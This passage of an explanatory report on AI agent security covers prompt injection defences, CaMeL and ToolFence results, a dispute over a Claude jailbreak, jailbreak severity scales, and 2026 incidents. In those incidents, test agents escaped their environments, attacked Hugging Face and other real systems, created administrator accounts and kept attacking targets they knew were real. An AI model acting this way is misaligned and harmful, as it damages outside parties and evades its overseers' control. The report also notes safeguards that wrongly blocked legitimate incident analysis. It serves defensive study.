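Faster detection can partly make up for jailbreaks being cheaper to find, and vice versa. Suppose a jailbreak costs a criminal $10,000 to find and brings in $1,000 a day until the developer blocks it. The attack pays only if the jailbreak lasts more than ten days. If automated search cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack pays after one day, so the developer has to respond ten times as fast to keep it unprofitable.

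A fast response does not help when a single success gives the attacker everything they want. But if that success depends on an agent's actions, limits on the agent's permissions can block those actions even if no filter recognises the prompt.

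## Can system design limit what a compromised agent can do?

System design can greatly limit the damage when an attack arrives in material the agent reads, but it does much less when the attacker is the agent's own user.

Ordinary software can check each action an agent proposes against a list of permissions. The attacker's wording has no effect on the result of this check, whereas new wording may get past a filter that looks for malicious text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences centred on the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers, so designers should harden the whole system around an unreliable model.

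### The payroll email

Suppose an employee of the engineering firm asks the office assistant to read the week's supplier emails and send Maria in accounts a list of what the firm owes. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll files to an outside address.

With no controls, the model reads the hidden text along with the invoices. The assistant can open the payroll folder and send email, so the firm's only protection is the model's training to ignore such instructions. If that training fails once, the assistant sends the payroll files outside the firm.

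Whether a filter stops an attack depends on how the attack is worded. If a filter catches 95% of injected texts and an attacker sends 20 emails with different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A filter's results on one set of attacks also may not predict its results on another. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. With this filter, 0.8% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, compared with 60.3% on AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps.

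Permission checks can stop this attack however persuasive the email is, provided the firm sets the right limits. The administrator could limit the assistant to the supplier mailbox during this task. The hidden text might still lead the model to try to open the payroll folder, but the file server would deny access. If the assistant needs the folder for other work, the administrator could instead let it send email only to addresses inside the firm, which would also stop the attack.

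### Limits on the agent's authority

The security principle of least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. A companion report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing agents and recommends setting permissions for each task, so that the assistant's access to the supplier mailbox would end when Maria has her list. This protection works even if the model itself is malicious. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent without write access can't delete protected data.

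Least privilege fails when the attack uses a permission that the task requires. If an assistant is allowed to pay invoices, an email with injected instructions can replace the supplier's account number without changing the payment tool or the amount. A list of permitted tools won't block this payment because the payment tool is on the list.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. The criminals who stole a company's API key used it for about three weeks, but a key that expired after an hour would have forced them to keep stealing new ones. An agent can still do serious harm in an hour. In the suspected ShinyHunters case, agents copied an average of about 60 sets of login tokens an hour.

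Network limits let an agent connect only to approved addresses, which would stop a script from uploading the payroll files to an attacker's server. But *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that these limits can't stop an agent from sharing too much with an approved address. The payroll attack would still work, because it needs only the firm's own mail service, which the firm has to approve.

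Isolation, or sandboxing, keeps the agent in a closed environment away from the firm's other systems. The Singapore report cites Anthropic's finding that isolation must cover both files and the network. An agent with open network access can send out anything in its workspace, while one with open file access may be able to change a system file and remove the network restriction. OpenAI's Codex agents start with network access off and can edit files only in the active workspace.

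Isolation works only if the deployer sets it up correctly. Huawei Cloud warns that without isolation, the open-source agent OpenClaw runs directly on the host computer with the user's permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent then controls the whole machine. Agents have also crossed boundaries that their operators expected to contain them.

Spending and rate caps limit the damage from permitted actions. If the assistant can pay out at most €5,000 a day and someone reviews the payments every ten working days, fraud can cost at most €50,000 before the review. But a cap on the number of emails does little against data theft, because one message can carry all the payroll files.

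An attacker can also stay below a cap, for example by leaking data a little at a time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests checking the history of actions as well as each action. But this may require statistical judgments, which bring back some of the errors that fixed rules avoid.

### Human approval

A firm can require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as sending confidential files outside the firm. It can be less strict about changes it can reverse from a backup. An attentive employee would probably reject the payroll email after seeing the unfamiliar address.

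However, people find it hard to stay attentive. Li, Cao and Xiao note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. An employee who gets 50 prompts a day sees about 12,500 in a working year, and perhaps only one of them is an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that people who click through prompts may create only "the illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel.

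Asking for approval less often should help. If the assistant can read and draft freely and asks only before something leaves the firm, the 50 prompts might fall to two or three. Each prompt should show the actual recipient and attachments, because hidden text in an email could also influence the assistant's description of what it is about to do.

### The Rule of Two

The payroll attack works because the assistant can read text from strangers, open private files and send messages outside the firm. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposed rule that no agent should have all three abilities at once. Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two", lets an agent work unsupervised with at most two of them. It counts changing data or systems as part of the same ability as sending messages.

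The engineering firm could follow the rule by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keeping it out of the payroll folder, or letting it write only to approved recipients. An administrator can apply any of these restrictions without understanding how the model works.

Under the rule, some useful agents can't run without supervision. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the firm's accounts and pays them needs all three abilities. The rule also doesn't prevent every harm. An assistant that can't send or change anything could still read a false invoice and give an employee the wrong total.

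### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a more precise design, CaMeL, in 2025. It lets an agent have all three abilities but keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the mechanism, which would handle Maria's list as follows:

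1. A planning model receives only the employee's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the supplier emails, extracts the amounts and sends the list to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the emails. The planning model never reads them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the amounts.
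4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The labels follow the data, so the finished list inherits the labels of the emails.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model. The text can't add a step that opens the payroll folder, because the planning model has already written the program. But it can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as €90,000 for a €9,000 invoice, and Maria's list would then be wrong.

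The policies matter when the task involves sensitive data. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the payroll files to the firm's accountant, whose address is in an email. An attacker might trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. This wouldn't change the plan, but a policy against sending private data to anyone without permission to read it would block the message. Someone at the firm has to write that policy and keep the list of permitted readers up to date.

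False data can also determine which part of a plan the interpreter carries out. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately, a false date can trigger a payment. The interpreter's labels can also miss the influence of untrusted data. For example, a program might mark an invoice "not urgent" and change the mark only if the email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the mark may keep its trusted label, even though the untrusted email determined the result.

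### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell by about a third, from 66.3% to 43.1%.

The loss seems to be smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each setup. The table shows four of the models:

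| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

Fable 5's completion rates cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. With refusals included, its rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6%. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

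CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13.4 percentage points with no measured gain in security, because no attack in the benchmark had worked on the model without it. CaMeL could still be useful for strong models, since Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might succeed, and CaMeL restricts what an injection can do even when the attack is new.

AgentDojo results probably understate how much CaMeL limits an agent's ability to complete tasks, because only six of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this. In some, the agent has to follow an instruction on a shop's checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models tested. An employee who tells the office assistant to "do what the client asks in this email"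 creates the same problem, because the planning model can't read the email.

The same test also showed that permissions are hard to set. Progent, which controls an agent's access to each tool, became much less useful because it could not reliably write accurate policies for larger sets of tools.

### Designs that followed CaMeL

ToolFence is meant to leave the agent more flexible. Before the task starts, a model that reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions lists the permitted actions. Each entry can specify where a value must come from and how often the agent may take the action. For example, an entry can allow one payment to the account on a named invoice. Ordinary software then checks every proposed call, so it blocks the payment if an attacker has replaced the account number. If the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to allow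 it.

With Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed 64.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, close to the undefended agent's 66.3%, and no attacks succeeded. Its runtime overhead was 1.63 times, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. The long attacks in AgentLAB were much harder to stop, succeeding 76.3% of the time with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. ToolFence's designers ran these comparisons, so another group should repeat them. The added flexibility also means that a model again makes some of the security decisions.

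CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL and asked the lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The lead agent copied the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

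The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped the few attacks that had still worked on MultiAgentDojo, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

Agents that work by viewing a screen and clicking are harder still to secure. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. But an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it as planned. Policies help little here, because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer.

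### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and ToolFence assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If an intruder with an employee's password asks the assistant to send the payroll files to an outside address, CaMeL's planning model can write a plan to do it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help, because the malicious instruction arrives as the user's request.

The firm's policies can still help if the user can't change them. If the administrator allows only three named people to receive payroll data, the same check stops the agent from sending it to anyone else, whether the instruction comes from the intruder or an injected email. The intruder can still misuse everything the employee is allowed to do, so limiting employees' permissions matters as much as limiting agents' permissions.

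These designs offer no protection when attackers run the agent themselves, as in Operation Snowball. They can supply their own tools, grant every permission and leave out the interpreter. Permission checks then have to run on the victims' systems.

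## What happens when a jailbreak is found after release?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak after release can retrain its classifiers, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it. The right response depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks as a result.

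### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
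| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

According to CNAS, US officials heard within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic mentions only Amazon. The Amazon researchers' prompting led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was "fix this code".

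Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and it took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone to comply. Its other models stayed available. CNAS notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

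The directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Its alarm is understandable. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When an official hears, three days after release, that someone has got past the safeguards, they can't yet know whether the technique lets people find only simple flaws or difficult ones too.

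CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CNAS doesn't say when Anthropic first learned of the problem, but at most three days had passed. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The complaint about speed also depends on how severe the jailbreak was, because three days would be a slow response to a dangerous jailbreak but not to a harmless one.

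Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, attackers could already get elsewhere anything they gained from Fable 5.

This is good evidence about the software flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw much more easily if someone points it to the right file. The same prompt might also have found flaws in other software that are harder to find.

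Anthropic's account also changed a little. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit writing, which it classes as high-risk, but it still called the bypass minor because other models could write the same exploit. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and thought the US response was disproportionate, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

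Anthropic also objected that if developers always had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That seems right, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every developer's models. But Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found them extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying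 the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI verified it.

The 99% figure applies to one specific technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. A skilled attacker would more likely change the technique, and the published figure does not cover variants. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 above $14,200, but the search did not target narrow ones.

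The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid, because the technique was a routine coding request and a model can't fix a flaw without finding it first. If programmers send a million debugging requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one more in every 1,000, 1,000 more requests a day go to a weaker model. An attacker could get the output the classifier withholds from Haiku 4.5, so if Anthropic's tests were fair, the fix prevented very little harm, and its main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension.

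### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to resolve because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Mythos models for cyber defence.

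The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
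| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The quality of the output affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only three are real. An attacker who can't tell which three has gained little, so the score should be low. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill at prompting AI models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces expert work on the first try would score highly on both measures, while one that does so only for someone very good at prompting would score lower on ease of weaponisation.

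The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a prompt that made a model repeat a beginner's hacking tutorial could score high for being easy to use and widely known. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while an SQL injection like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

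The calculated level is a minimum. Anthropic allows a rater to raise it for reasons such as these:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no fix that it can apply soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other known ones.

Nobody may lower the calculated level. Anthropic doesn't explain this restriction, but a developer rating a jailbreak of its own product would usually prefer a low level, and the rule stops it from lowering the result directly. The protection is partial because the developer can also choose the scores, and could get a low level by judging that the capability gain was zero.

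### How the Log4Shell example works

Anthropic illustrates how the axes combine with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw and nothing else. Before the flaw became public, the capability gain would have been high, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. Breadth would have been zero, because the jailbreak worked on only one flaw. If the total came out too low, a rater could have raised the level, since Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely used software.

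Today the same jailbreak is CJS-0 because it gives an attacker no capability gain, and it would still be CJS-0 even if it were public and worked every time.

A jailbreak's level is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment. It can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak, because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Mythos. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would be much less useful to an attacker once GLM-5.3 was available. Its level would fall because fixing it would do less to protect Chrome's users, even though they would be in more danger than before.

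### Applying the scale to Amazon's finding

The scores below are an estimate from the public facts, not an official rating:

| Axis | Public facts | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero, if Anthropic's tests were fair |
| Breadth | The technique found several flaws in a specific codebase | Low, but probably above zero |
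| Ease of weaponisation | The prompt was reportedly a short request to fix code, but the model wrote exploit code in only one case | Medium to high |
| Discoverability | Programmers make similar requests every day | High |

The result is CJS-0, because a capability gain of zero stops the scoring. If the technique had helped attackers even slightly, the higher scores for ease and discoverability would have counted towards the total. Nearly the whole dispute therefore depends on the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic had already made that comparison for GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, but its claim was probably not enough to reassure the government, because the company had a stake in the outcome. A neutral laboratory could have settled the dispute by repeating the test.

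### CNAS's proposal

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, which overlap with those of the CJS scale:

| CNAS axis | Nearest CJS axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Breadth | CNAS includes other domains, such as biological weapons, while CJS covers only cybersecurity |
| Depth | None | CNAS distinguishes a single answer, a conversation and a long agentic task |
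| Unlocks | Capability gain | Very similar, since both give low ratings to abilities that are already available |
| Diffusion | Discoverability | CNAS also considers how many people could reproduce the technique |

For agents, it is also useful to rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning how many steps of a task it gets the agent to complete. If a jailbreak gets only one answer, the attacker still has to do the rest of the work, but an agent that keeps working through 20 steps may carry out the whole attack. The CJS scale partly captures depth under ease of weaponisation, where the score rises as the model does more of the work, but a rater who considers only how quickly a prompt succeeds could miss it.

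CNAS doesn't combine its four axes into a single score, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do. It pays more attention to who makes the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then judge the severity, share information within the government and decide when it was safe to publish. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

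The government's response would depend on the assessment. CNAS suggests fixing the specific jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to users with verified identities or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims secure their systems.

Under this process, officials would have compared Fable 5 with other models before deciding on a response. They would still have had few options, because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality and so had to cut off everyone. A developer can't build an identity check for a huge number of users in one evening, so a limited suspension is possible only if the check already exists.

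Outsiders may find it hard to trust a government assessment that stays secret. Semafor's *View* reported in August 2026 that the White House had discussed a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details. The White House was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's columnist acknowledged that a secret process inspires little confidence, but thought some findings about offensive capabilities could be worth keeping private. The government could perhaps publish its criteria and keep the attack methods secret.

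### Criticism and revision of the scale

Resilient Cyber mainly criticizes the CJS scale for ignoring where the model is deployed. It compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies and US agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide what to fix first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for such circumstances.

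A jailbreak's severity rating can also understate the harm to a particular deployer. Suppose an intruder uses a jailbreak to make the engineering firm's office assistant delete the project archive. The jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 because it gave the intruder no new hacking ability, yet the firm has lost years of work. A deployer therefore needs its own assessment of what the agent can reach and what it can do without approval. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't make one, because most didn't adjust CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

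It also objects that the companies whose models are rated control the scale. It would prefer the scale to be run by a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. The author is a founding member of that scoring project and so has a stake in it. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

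Anthropic used the CJS scale for Fable 5.1 in September. In November the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of an industry framework for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework grades capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak, so the main ideas in Anthropic's draft now have broader support. But the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kumari notes, so the objection about control still applies.

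Other scales, such as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, use different criteria. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the output is. A prompt that works on every major model could score high on this scale and still be CJS-0 if attackers can already get its output without a jailbreak. A headline about a "severe" jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the scale.

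### How developers receive and handle reports

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic began with an invite-only programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of safeguards it hadn't yet released. The standing programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, covers deployed systems and is also meant to be the central place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

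That programme is mainly for universal jailbreaks, not narrow techniques such as Amazon's. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. This should help, because outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find, as AI Frontiers argues. A researcher without one may publish the jailbreak or take it to the government, and either can be worse for the developer than a private report.

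Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. If the team confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to disable power grids, Anthropic will immediately start applying temporary measures.

Confirming reported jailbreaks could become the bottleneck. If researchers submit 200 reports a week and each takes two hours to reproduce, the team needs 400 hours a week, or ten full-time employees. Quickly estimating severity helps the team decide which reports to reproduce first, though it has to do this before it knows whether the jailbreaks work.

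Anthropic has also made voluntary commitments to the US government. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate and notify the appropriate officials, then share the new safeguards so that they can run their own tests. It will also give them its reports on attackers before publication. If a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. The announcement sets no specific deadline for notifying anyone.

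### What a developer can fix quickly

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can act within hours if it already has the necessary tools. It can close accounts, make a classifier stricter or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. It can also search stored conversations for other people who used the same technique. Anthropic gives this kind of search as a reason for keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days.

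Training a new classifier takes longer. Anthropic announced its fix 18 days after the directive, though it doesn't say how much of that time went into training rather than testing and negotiation. For a serious jailbreak, the developer therefore needs a temporary measure while it works on a permanent fix.

Some jailbreaks depend on an ability that the developer wants to keep. Anthropic could block Amazon's technique only by also blocking more ordinary debugging, and it can't remove the model's ability to find flaws without making the model a worse programmer. New variants also keep appearing, and 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* says that fixes keep being made but never hold permanently.

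Updating the model can't take back what an attacker has already obtained. If a jailbroken model has written a working exploit, the attacker can keep using the exploit after the model's developer closes the account and retrains the classifier. The maintainers of the vulnerable software then have to fix it, and its users have to install the fix. The model's developer can help by telling the maintainers what the model found, but only if it still has the conversation.

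An urgent fix can also disrupt deployers who did nothing wrong. Firms that relied on Fable 5 lost it on a Friday evening without warning, and when the model returned, the new classifier blocked some coding requests that had worked before. The engineering firm could reduce the disruption by testing its office assistant with a second model in advance. It should also repeat its tests after each change to the safeguards, because a task that used to finish may now stop halfway through.

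## How did companies respond when their agents attacked outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had jailbroken them. Most were being tested or used internally by their developers, often with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do. A response plan limited to jailbreaks would not have covered these incidents, because there was no hostile user to ban or jailbreak to patch.

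These incidents are the best-documented examples of how developers respond when an agent does harm, because the companies published dated accounts of what they did. They are weaker evidence of how often a deployed agent will attack someone. After one incident, OpenAI repeated the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software in place, and reported that this setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

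### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers outside the test environment and messaged each other about them, although they were supposed to work separately.

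Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They also reported the attack to the police and other authorities, and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. At that point they knew that an AI agent system had attacked them, but not whose it was.

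Hugging Face first tried to investigate using other companies' commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards wrongly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

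On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of machines. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

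OpenAI had to do more than stop the first runs to contain its agents. In the early hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The staff also cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July they had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had missed.

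### The training pause and the outside reviews

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI had reason to think that training had contributed to this attack. It found in old records that attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training had rewarded them. Without a pause, further training could have taught the next model the same behavior.

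OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page review. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June and the break-in to OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The groups could therefore check how the agents carried out the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped it weeks earlier. OpenAI says it is still reviewing that question itself.

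A second episode raised doubts about how much OpenAI discloses. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

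### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

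Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the models did have access. They attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

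Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The false information explains much of what happened, but Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models behave better. Closing the network connection alone would not correct Opus 4.7's behaviour.

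Anthropic later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four took place in tests built by the same partner, and concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations. OpenAI has reported that its models also went beyond the intended limits of tests by other outside evaluators, including one by the UK's AISI, so the problem isn't limited to one supplier.

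### The Medicare statistics portal

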